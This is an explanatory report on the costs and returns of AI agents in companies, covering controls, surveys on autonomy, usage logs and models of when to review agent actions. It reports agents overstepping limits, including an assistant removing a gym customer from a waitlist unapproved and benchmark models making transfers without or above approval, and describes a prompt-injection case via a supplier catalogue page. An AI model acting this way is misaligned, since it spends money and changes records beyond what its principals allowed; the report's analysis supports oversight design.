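# AI agents in companies: the returns from autonomy and the spending on control

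## What does a company hand over when it deploys an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, working through other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, reconcile accounts and pay bills. A company that deploys an agent gives it access to company systems, the right to change things in them, and sometimes the right to spend company money. The company has to decide what the agent may do and how many of its actions a person will review before they take effect. Review takes paid staff time and delays the work, but without it mistakes get through, and a few of them cost far more than the review would have. The return from agents and the spending on control therefore depend on each other, and both depend on the access and rights the company grants at the start.

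### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue or answer text. By itself, the model can only produce text. An agent adds tools, credentials and memory. Tools are functions the model can call to search a database, send an email or post a payment. Credentials are the keys and passwords that make other systems accept those calls, and memory is the stored record of earlier steps and facts. A surrounding program runs these parts in a loop. *HADA* (2025), a proposed design for aligning agents' decisions with those of people, describes the loop in a common pattern called ReAct as a cycle of thought, action and observation.

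When a supplier's invoice arrives as a PDF, the model extracts the supplier's name and the amount, then outputs a request to look up the supplier. The surrounding program runs that query under the agent's credentials and returns the result to the model. The model then requests the purchase order, compares the amounts, and either requests another record or proposes a payment, choosing each step based on the previous result. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) divides the work of paying suppliers into jobs that include capturing the invoice data, validating it against purchase orders and contracts, spotting duplicates, proposing payments, and executing them, which is the only step that moves money.

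A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an agent but only produces text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, distinguishes generative AI, which produces content for people to use, from agents, which plan and act through other software. A chatbot's wrong answer about an invoice does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have sent its wrong answer to the bank.

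Long before language models existed, companies automated invoices with scripts that execute fixed steps. A script does the same thing every time it gets the same input, and it fails on an invoice whose layout its programmer did not foresee. An agent can handle the unexpected layout, but the agencies point out that it may act differently even on identical prompts, because the model's output is partly random and the agent's surroundings change. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four of the newest models 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. On the 25 tasks that came as a single instruction, Gemini 4 Argon fully completed 19 at least once but none on all eight attempts. The most consistent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 8 of the 25 on all eight attempts. One clean test run is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform on the next run, though it is good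 evidence for a script.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

People often confuse three properties of an agent. Capability is what the agent could do without restrictions. Authority covers the systems the company lets the agent access, the actions it may take there, and the money or data it may commit. Autonomy is the share of its actions it takes without a person reviewing them first.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy and little authority, or the reverse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't have to rise with capability. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running in the background all day with nobody watching. It has almost complete autonomy but almost no authority. Another of their examples has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback.

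Real deployments differ in the same way. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two agents at their employer, ExxonMobil. One helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks, but the company withholds the authority to act and lets it only advise, because nobody can fix a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well. The other agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data, and the team judges that it could do the whole job alone. It has the authority to launch repairs, but the company limits its autonomy by having a person approve the consequential ones, since a bad repair can corrupt every data system downstream.

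An agent can also have more authority than anyone intended. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August 2026 ABC News report that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The booking system evidently accepted the changes, which is all that permission means for software. Withholding a credential restrains an agent whether or not the model follows its instructions.

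### The basic controls

Controls are the ways a company limits what an agent does. The six agencies recommend nearly all the kinds of control below. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, also calls for a way to shut agents down and retire them properly, since a forgotten agent may keep its access.

| Control | What it does |
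|---|---|
| Identity | The agent gets an account and keys of its own, so that other systems can tell it apart from staff and from other agents. |
| Permissions | The company sets what the agent may read or change; under the rule of least privilege, it gets only the access its task requires. |
| Approval | A person agrees to an action before it takes effect. |
| Spending limit | The payment system refuses sums above a cap, per payment or per period. |
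| Logs | The system records each action, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. |
| Monitoring | People or programs watch the agent at work and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. |
| Stop | An operator halts the agent at once and withdraws its credentials. |
| Rollback | The company restores the last known safe state, where the action allows it. |

### One invoice in four settings

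*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing an agent's errors back to the material it works from, describes an example in which a consulting firm bills $45,000. The agent finds that the supplier is approved and low-risk, finds a purchase order for exactly $45,000, and treats the match as satisfactory. But since October 2024 company policy has required the procurement department to review any invoice above $25,000, and nobody has updated the agent's written procedure, which treats invoices under $50,000 as standard. The agent also retrieved two warnings, a supplier entry that called for procurement review and a purchase order that showed procurement's approval as pending.

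How much a company loses from such an error depends on how much control it has given the agent. Engineers have graded automation by degree of control since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation. The history in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with that scale. Four levels are enough to describe how an agent might handle an invoice. Zheng and colleagues expect most corporate agents to stay at levels where a person still acts on the agent's advice or supervises its actions.

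In the most cautious setting, the agent reads and matches the invoice and drafts a payment, which a clerk checks and enters. This saves the clerk the reading and typing, which can be most of the job. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), a comparison on legal invoices, human reviewers took 194 to 316 seconds per invoice at a cost of $4.17 to $4.47, while language models took as little as 3.6 seconds and cost between $0.003 and $0.13. A clerk who distrusts the draft and redoes the whole check loses most of that saving, while one who trusts it too much pays the $45,000 without procurement's review. The agent doesn't have permission to pay by itself, so the clerk's check has to catch any error.

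A company that wants more of the clerk's time back can let the agent make the payment once a manager approves it. The manager then bears the review cost, which is the cost of having a person check one action before it takes effect. If the approval screen shows only that the supplier is approved and the amount matches, the manager approves the $45,000 payment. If the screen also shows procurement's pending status, the manager has a chance to stop it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that people who receive verification requests too often may approve them without proper checks.

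An agent may also act without waiting for approval. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the agent had to obtain approval before a financial action. Of the 255 attempts that went ahead with the action, 41 broke this rule: 31 had no approval, five exceeded the approved amount and five fell short of it. Not every model did this, as Grok 4.7 broke the rule in none of its 67 attempts. In one run, Gemini saw that its revised request was pending but still transferred $51,800, though it was authorized to transfer only $43,650, and the simulated bank processed the transfer. Approval is a dependable control only if the payment system blocks the action until approval arrives.

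With more autonomy, the agent pays by itself within limits, and people check a sample afterwards. Suppose it may pay known suppliers up to $5,000, a manager approves anything larger, and a clerk inspects one payment in twenty. The manager now saves time as well. The $45,000 invoice would still go to the manager, but small errors can fall under the limit. In one *Bank-World* task, the agents credited a customer with refunds that already had the processing fees taken off, then charged the fees again. All four models made this mistake, in 27 of 32 attempts, and it usually left the customer $344.20 short.

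No sensible spending limit catches a mistake of that size, but sampling eventually can. If a share *e* of payments contains an error and the clerk inspects a random share *s*, the clerk finds the first error after about 1/(*e* × *s*) payments on average, assuming they recognise it. If the clerk inspects one payment in twenty, that means about 20 payments when every payment contains an error, and about 2,000 when one in a hundred does. Sampling is a form of verification, the work of establishing that an agent's output is correct and does what somebody intended. Its drawback here is that bad payments go out until the clerk finds one.

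With the most autonomy, the agent pays whatever passes its own checks, and nobody approves the payments or routinely samples them. The whole accounts department saves time. But the agent pays the $45,000 without procurement's review, and may do the same with every similar invoice between $25,000 and $50,000 until someone corrects the written procedure. Errors can also be much larger than a double fee. In an equipment-financing task, Claude Opus 5.5 had authority to pay suppliers only instalments, but in five of eight attempts it paid their full remaining balances, $21,320 too much each time.

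Attackers can also exploit an agent's access. The six agencies give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the logs. Monitoring, logs and a way to stop the agent limit how long such problems last, but they mostly work after money has left, and restoring the company's own records does not reverse a bank transfer.

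Rupawalla concludes that companies should not yet use agents unsupervised for financial workflows. The test tasks are simulated, and many are more complicated than paying an ordinary supplier's bill, so the failure rates do not apply to an accounts department. The conclusion still looks right for payments of any size, and it fits the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

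### Authority moves, responsibility stays

A company delegates to an AI agent when it moves the agent from drafting towards acting alone. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from splitting work into parts because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. They would match the authority an agent gets to the task. Irreversible steps, such as sending an email or executing a trade, call for stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Work that is easy to verify requires less trust than work that is hard to judge. By these standards, a company could hand over invoice capture and matching well before payment. Tomašev and colleagues also propose graduated authority, under which an agent without a track record starts with transaction caps and mandatory oversight and gains freedom as it proves reliable.

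In the definition given by Tomašev and colleagues, the agent takes on responsibility and accountability along with authority. That makes some sense in the markets they have in mind, where an agent would post a financial stake before starting a task, forfeit it for bad work, and depend on its reputation for the next job. An invoice agent inside a company has no stake to forfeit and cannot repay anyone, so the company hands over only authority. Zheng and colleagues, writing from inside a company, place accountability with the organisation that delegates and hold that no agent should run with more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar rule to chains of agents, in which nobody who accepts a task can escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor.

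Within the company, the wrong person can still be held responsible. Tomašev and colleagues adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person without meaningful control is included mainly to take the blame. A manager who has a few seconds to check each of several hundred payments a day is close to that position.

### What counts as a return

Return on investment is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost. The result depends heavily on which gains and costs the company counts. For example, an invoice agent might save $150,000 worth of work a year, while the software costs $60,000 and reviewers, logs and monitoring cost another $40,000. The return is 50% on the full cost of $100,000, but 150% if the company counts only the software.

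The gain is often measured less reliably than the cost. A self-reported return is an estimate by the people or companies that use the tool, not a gain measured against a comparison group. A stricter test is EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), which is roughly a company's revenue minus its operating costs. Several surveys on AI use it as their measure of profit. The $150,000 adds to EBIT only if the company pays for fewer hours or uses the freed hours to earn or save money elsewhere. If the clerks just have less to do, the time saved is real but EBIT stays the same.

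## How much authority do companies give their agents?

There are no official statistics on how much authority companies give their AI agents. Government statisticians count the businesses that use any kind of AI, while figures on agents come mostly from surveys that consultancies, technology sellers and trade publications run or pay for. The share of companies that let AI act without approval ranges across surveys from 10% to 59%, mostly because the researchers asked different questions.

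### AI use in the official figures

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses continuously and publishes results every two weeks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it added detailed AI questions to the survey. The sample was about 1.2 million businesses, of which around 10% responded, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). This produced some 117,000 responses, far more than any survey of agents has.

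Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, so a firm that used it only for bookkeeping or marketing could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. According to EIG, an American policy institute, the share of firms using AI under the old question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The first figure under the new question was 17.3%. Most of the apparent jump that autumn comes from the change in wording.

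Growth since then has been slow. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stays between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. AI is much more common in large firms, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. Because most businesses are small, the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at firms that use it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

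Commercial surveys can give very different results from other sources. The European's *Europe emphasises AI governance as North America moves faster towards autonomy* covers a survey of 600 IT decision-makers for Digitate, a software vendor. Every organisation in the survey had adopted AI, but IT managers at companies of interest to a vendor are far from representative of employers in general.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) provides little information about agents. Its questionnaire lists "virtual agents" as one example of AI, alongside voice recognition and machine learning, but has no question about what the AI may access or whether a person approves its actions. Its closest question is whether AI took over tasks from employees. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms used AI solely to supplement people's work. Among firms that had replaced tasks,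 71% had replaced only a small number. This suggests limited delegation, though an agent that supplements a clerk's work may still take many steps that the clerk never sees.

### Agents at scale

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, asks about agents in its survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously. In May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their company was scaling such agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

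Respondents count as scaling agents if they do so in just one function, and no more than 12% of all respondents are scaling them in any given function. Scaling also doesn't determine how much authority an agent has. A company whose agent drafts ten thousand payments a month for clerks to check and enter is using the agent at scale, but the agent cannot make payments itself.

Stricter definitions give lower figures. In an HFS Research survey of 505 decision-makers at very large companies, presented by the IT services company Infosys (2026), only 14% worked at companies in the stage HFS calls scaling. Another 6% were at companies in the stage above it, which have begun to embed agents across the whole enterprise. In *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), the research firm Forrester reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority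 had them in meaningful production beyond what it calls "agentish" chatbots.

Journalists also confuse AI with agents when they report on surveys. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI of any kind across the enterprise. NDTV's *Firms Bet Big On Agentic AI, But Return-On-Investment Questions Remain* reports this as nearly 45% of companies having already scaled AI agents.

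### Acting without approval

Four surveys cover approval more directly. The market research company Vanson Bourne carried out the largest for Avanade, a technology consultancy. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* and The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* report different parts of its results. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* summarises a study of large American companies. The Russian trade site Sostav reports on a survey by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* reports on one by Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies.

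| Survey | Who answered | What the figure covers | Share | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avanade | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, August–September 2026 | AI in the respondent's team acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without human approval | 54–59%, by type of AI | Sells help with deploying AI |
| PYMNTS | Large US companies, November 2026 study; the summary gives no sample size | The company would let agents complete tasks with approval, or act independently | 20% | Trade publisher; the summary names no sponsor |
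| TCS | More than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and 12 industries | The company lets agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's agreement | 10% | Sells IT services and consulting |
| Genpact | 545 senior executives in 11 industries | The company is comfortable with agents that have "domain-level or broad autonomy" | 22% | Sells outsourced business processes and AI services |

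Sponsors' interests don't explain the spread very well. Avanade, whose parent companies are Microsoft and Accenture, sells AI deployment to large companies (Avanade, 2024), so it has a reason to show that other companies already let AI act alone. But TCS is in much the same business, and its survey has the lowest figure of the four. It describes its business as IT services and consulting in its announcement of a separate study of retailers (TCS, 2026).

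Avanade's headline share combines two answers that describe quite different arrangements. For generative AI, 54% of managers gave one or the other. According to the Tribune's breakdown, only 19% said the technology completes defined processes from beginning to end without routine human approval. The other 35% or so said it acts within rules without routine review. This weaker description would fit an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders but has no permission to pay, and also one that pays small invoices under a spending limit. Another 29% said their organisation requires explicit human approval before generative AI acts.

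The figures also cover more than agents. Managers answered separately for five kinds of AI, and Help Net Security reports the highest figure, 59%, for conversational AI and virtual agents. The figure for robotic process automation is 56%, but this software runs fixed scripts, which companies generally install so that nobody has to approve each step. It would be odd if companies gave generative AI almost exactly as much freedom, so the respondents may have been describing a general attitude to automation.

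PYMNTS asked about authority more than autonomy. In its study, 89% of companies use agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. An agent with that restriction could still search directories without review, so its owner could truthfully report an autonomous system to Avanade and a tightly restricted one to PYMNTS. The 20% who would allow more include companies that would still require approval, so fewer than 20% would let agents act alone. PYMNTS also asked what companies would allow, which may differ from what their agents do now.

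The TCS question is much stricter. To count, a company's agent has to decide alone in several functions, so a company whose agent settles refunds by itself, but only in customer service, would not qualify. Sostav also reports that only 9% of companies use agents that can safely coordinate work across different company applications, which helps explain why so few qualify.

Genpact's *Autonomy Requires Trust in AI* reports that 22% of companies are comfortable with domain-level or broad autonomy. Express Computer shortens this to "broad autonomy", which makes the companies sound bolder, since freedom within one domain is much less than freedom across the business. In practice, nearly 80% of organisations run agents in supervised modes, where people keep final approval over most actions.

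Accounting for these differences brings the survey results much closer together. Probably around one in five large companies let AI finish work without routine approval, based on Avanade's 19% and the roughly 20% in Genpact's survey that do not run agents under supervision. PYMNTS's figure implies a somewhat lower share. This estimate is rough because the questions still differ and none of the samples represents companies in general.

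### What managers know about their own agents

All four surveys depend on executives and managers knowing what their systems do. Help Net Security points out that Avanade's figures reflect what managers believe is running. A manager may know that the company bought an agent with an approval step but not that somebody later switched the step off.

Companies may overstate their progress with AI. In the Brazilian part of Avanade's survey, according to Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*, 79.6% of managers said their company publicly presents itself as more mature in AI than it is. Across all countries, 77% called their own teams established, advanced or "AI-first", but only 18% said they had reorganized their teams' work around AI. Respondents' rank also seems to affect their answers. IDM's *Australia Trails Singapore on AI Maturity, Study Finds* covers a survey in which 50%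 of Australian founders and top executives were prepared to delegate more to AI than current governance allows, against 39% of the managers below them. A survey that reaches mainly chief executives may therefore find more appetite for autonomy than one that reaches department heads.

AI can also have more autonomy than managers realize. In Avanade's survey, 31% of respondents reported that unapproved tools were in use, and 45% believed that their people use AI output without checking it. The AI's work may then go through unreviewed even where the company formally requires approval.

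Accenture reports that half of the employees it surveyed regularly work with AI agents. Forrester found that only a small share of companies run agents in production, so many of those employees are probably counting an ordinary chatbot as an agent.

### What usage logs show

Logs record what an agent did, regardless of what its owner believes it did. The most detailed public analysis of them comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and lets other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic has a financial interest in people using agents more, but it can observe things that surveys can't capture. In its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude classify millions of interactions and did not read the transcripts themselves.

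By default, Claude Code users must approve each action the agent takes. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic interprets these differences as users moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

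The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. These measurements predate the current models, and long unattended runs are probably more common now.

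Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users who showed expertise in the task got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices, so the people best able to judge the work also let the agent do more between instructions.

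The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody sits at the keyboard. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People are least likely to approve an agent's actions in advance in this kind of use, so figures from interactive sessions probably understate how much agents do alone.

Anthropic could examine only single tool calls, not whole sessions, for the agents that other companies build. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% showed some human involvement. The 73% is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. A person can also count as involved by giving the agent instructions, without approving its actions. But customers may review an agent's work later,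 in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Some of the calls may have been tests rather than real work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

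### Why IT and software come first

McKinsey's respondents most often report scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, with 10% to 12% of the whole sample doing so in each. At technology companies, 31% report scaling them in software engineering. The concentration is even stronger in Anthropic's logs, where software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Counting calls exaggerates the lead because writing software takes many small file edits, but coding would probably still come first on a fairer count.

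AI in general has spread differently from agents. Bonney and colleagues found that businesses with AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Writing and editing is by far the most common task for generative AI. A chatbot can draft an advertisement without access to any company system, and someone will normally read the draft before it goes out. An agent needs systems it can operate, and programmers and IT departments already have many of them.

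Tinkoff and colleagues argue that companies are scaling AI where it has the most potential value for their industry, and point to retailers using agents in marketing and manufacturers using them in supply chains. This can't be the whole explanation, because their respondents most often report cost savings from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, and none of these is among the top three functions for agents.

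Ease of checking probably matters at least as much. A programmer can run the agent's code, test it and compare it with the previous version before anyone depends on it, and can restore the old version if the change is bad. Software engineers were also the first to build and use agents on a large scale, so they have had longer to learn what to trust. Knowledge management, which is mostly finding and organising what a company already knows, has a different advantage because an agent can do much of the work with read-only access. That is close to the limit most companies in the PYMNTS study would set.

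Even within software, agents are moving towards work with more at stake. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it and monitoring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can take down a service that customers are using, while testing usually catches those in a draft program.

Finance has moved more slowly towards agents, although AI is already common in some of its routine work. In the PYMNTS study, 46% of the companies in the top third for AI use apply it to invoice processing and reconciliation, compared with 26% in the bottom third. These figures cover software that reads invoices as well as agents that might pay them. Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in finance, law and medicine than in programming, because checking an agent's answer in those fields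 can take a lot of effort.

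## When does it pay to let an agent act without approval?

It pays to let an agent act without approval when checking the action would cost more than the harm the check would prevent. This rule is hard to apply because errors can spread from one action to the next, and companies rarely know how much harm to expect. Several recent papers model the decision, but mostly with assumed numbers, so their models are more useful for understanding what the answer depends on than for deciding how much autonomy a company should allow.

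### A cost model of approval

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) set out a simple model of the choice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The agent's autonomy is *a*, a share between 0 and 1, and the review cost per action is *c*. The expected harm from one unreviewed action is *h*, the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. If one payment in a hundred is wrong and a wrong payment costs $60 on average, *h* is $0.60.

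The model also allows for errors that spread. In the authors' example, a procurement agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier plants text in its catalogue page instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and buys at 20% above the market price, forty times before the monthly review. If every order is at the limit, the company overpays by about 8,300 rupees each time and more than 330,000 in total. A clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order. A number *b* represents how strongly errors spread as autonomy rises, and the expected cost per action is:

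cost = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *ba*)

The first part is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, *b* is zero, and the company should review everything when *h* is above *c* and nothing when it is below. If errors do spread, each increase in autonomy adds more harm than the one before. The company should then reduce review until the extra harm from one more unreviewed action equals the cost of reviewing it. This happens at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*bh*), as long as the result is between 0 and 1.

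Suppose a review costs $2, which is about two and a half minutes of a clerk's time at $50 an hour, and *b* is 1.5.

| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best autonomy | Cost per action at the best autonomy | Cost if the company reviews everything | Cost if it reviews nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 100% | $1.25 | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| $0.60 | 78% | $1.46 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| $1.60 | 8% | $1.98 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
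| $2.00 or more | 0% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 or more |

When the expected harm is $0.60, the best mix saves 54 cents per action compared with full review, but only 4 cents compared with no review. At $1.60, the best mix barely improves on full review, while dropping review would double the cost.

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that full autonomy doesn't pay when errors spread, but under their formula it can if the harm is low enough. With these numbers, the cutoff is $0.50, a quarter of the review cost. They also say that harm equal to a third of the review cost gives 78% autonomy, but that result requires harm of 30% of the review cost, and an exact third would give 67%. Such a small change in harm moves the answer by eleven percentage points, so a company would need a good estimate of the harm to use the formula directly.

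### When nobody knows the harm

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or *b* for working agents. They suggest that readers estimate both by logging an agent's actions for a week and classifying each one as correct or harmful. This could work for frequent, small errors. But an error that affects one payment in 10,000 and costs $6,000 also gives an *h* of $0.60, and there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 payments. A company whose log missed it would estimate the harm at zero and stop reviewing.

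Underestimating the harm is more expensive than overestimating it. A company that believes *h* is $0.60 when it is really $1.60 leaves 78% of actions unreviewed and pays $3.14 per action, $1.16 more than necessary. A company that makes the opposite mistake leaves 8% unreviewed and pays $1.89, $0.43 more than necessary. If the two values are equally likely, the best share to leave unreviewed is 27%, so a company that is unsure of the harm should review more actions than it would if it averaged 8% and 78% and left 43% unreviewed.

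A company can also change an agent's authority as it learns more about the agent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that does this continuously through Bayesian learning, revising an estimate as each new result comes in. The policy depends on the company finding out which actions were wrong, and review is one of the main ways to do that. A company that stops reviewing saves the cost of review but loses much of its evidence about *h*. The cost model leaves out the value of this evidence, so following it probably leads to too little review of new agents, whose error rates are still unknown.

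The harm also depends on how the company sets up the work. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that an agent's actions can diverge from what the company wants, even though the agent has no desire for more leisure or a larger budget, as an employee might. Its written instructions are never complete, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It also acts on information that nobody at the company has seen, such as the supplier's catalogue page. Passing work through several agents adds to the problem. If each handover loses 3% of the original intent, five handovers lose about 14% and ten about 26%.

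### When reviewers miss errors

The cost model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they prevented only 70% of the harm, then with an *h* of $1.60 the best level of autonomy would rise from 8% to 18%, and the cost per action from $1.98 to $2.40, assuming that errors which get past a reviewer don't spread. Less effective review is therefore a reason to review fewer actions, but it also makes the agent more expensive to use.

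How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on how hard they look, and the amount of checking that suits them may not suit the company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs the rewards for success against the effort. The company gains more than the worker from a correct result and loses more from a wrong one, but gives less weight to the worker's effort.

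In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. Suppose one worker needs 2.5 units of effort to do a task by hand and is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. Delegating saves the 2.5 units but lowers the worker's expected rewards by 1.4 units, so the worker delegates every task without checking, and the company loses about 1.9 units per task. Another worker, equally good at the task but much better at spotting errors, also delegates every task but finds checking worthwhile. If this worker's detection ability is 1 on the paper's scale, the formulas imply that the worker catches 58% of the AI's errors and gets about 80% of tasks right. The company then gains about 1.7 units per task.

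In Huang and colleagues' model, neither worker is biased or mistaken about the AI. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating every similar task, so a slight change in ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating all of it. A more accurate AI can also reduce the value of some workers to the company, because they delegate too much to it. These results come from a model with settings chosen for illustration, but they suggest that a company that requires approval will get only as much checking as its approvers find worthwhile. For example, an invoice clerk whose bonus depends on speed has little reason to open the purchase order.

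### Choosing which actions to review

The cost model treats all of an agent's actions as equally risky, so it doesn't matter which ones the company reviews. In practice, most companies have some idea which actions are risky. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day, of which 900 are routine, with an expected harm of $0.10 each, and 100 are unusual, with an expected harm of $5.10 each. The average is $0.60, so a company that can't tell them apart should review about 22% at random, at a total cost of $1.46 per payment. A company that can tell them apart and reviews only the 100 unusual payments does fewer than half as many reviews, and its total cost is about $0.43 per payment, assuming that errors spread only among payments of the same kind.

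In this example, knowing which payments to check is therefore worth about a dollar per payment, while reviewing the best random share of payments instead of none was worth 4 cents. Companies that want more from their agents should probably focus on sorting actions by risk before they worry about the overall percentage to review. Sorting can fail, though, as it did when an outdated procedure classed the $45,000 invoice as standard.

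Darapaneni and colleagues also conclude that a company should set autonomy separately for each type of action. They add two limits on the choice. The law may require a person to take part whatever it costs; their example is decisions with legal effects on individuals under European data protection law. A company may also have too few reviewers, and must then hire more, give the agent less work, or accept the harm from what they can't check.

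Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an agent's output that reviewers must check to meet a quality target:

minimum share = (target accuracy − agent's accuracy) / (agent's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the target is 80%, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they check. To reach the target, they have to check at least 85% of the output. A more accurate agent may need almost as much review if the target is also higher. If an agent is right 97% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they have to check 83% of its output to reach 99%. If they catch only 60%, they can't reach 99% even by checking everything. These figures assume that reviewers can't tell in advance where the errors are. If they could sort the output by risk of error and check the riskiest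 first, they would have less to check.

When review is limited, Azevedo's theory concentrates supervised delegation on tasks that the agent gets right about 75% of the time. On much harder tasks, reviewers would have to redo most of the work, and on much easier ones they would rarely find a mistake. This is sensible when all errors cost about the same, but the formula doesn't include the size of the loss. A company should still review a million-dollar transfer by an agent that is right 99% of the time.

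By correcting an agent's errors, reviewers can also hide how much they are still needed. Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its work right and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, so that 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent is ready to work alone, but without reviewers, accuracy would fall back to 67%. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends basing an agent's authority on its accuracy before corrections. Doing so takes little extra work if the company plans for it, because the approval system only has to record the agent's proposals along with the reviewers' changes.

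### Cheap work and expensive checking

Agents are getting better and cheaper, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that review will become the main constraint on what companies can safely do with AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result.

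In the model, the cost of automating a task rises with its complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is the expert's wage times the feedback delay, divided by the expert's experience. Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether work was done well, which ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can often foresee the outcome, which reduces the effective delay. But they are scarce, and if their pay rises faster than their skill at checking, hiring a better expert makes verification more expensive.

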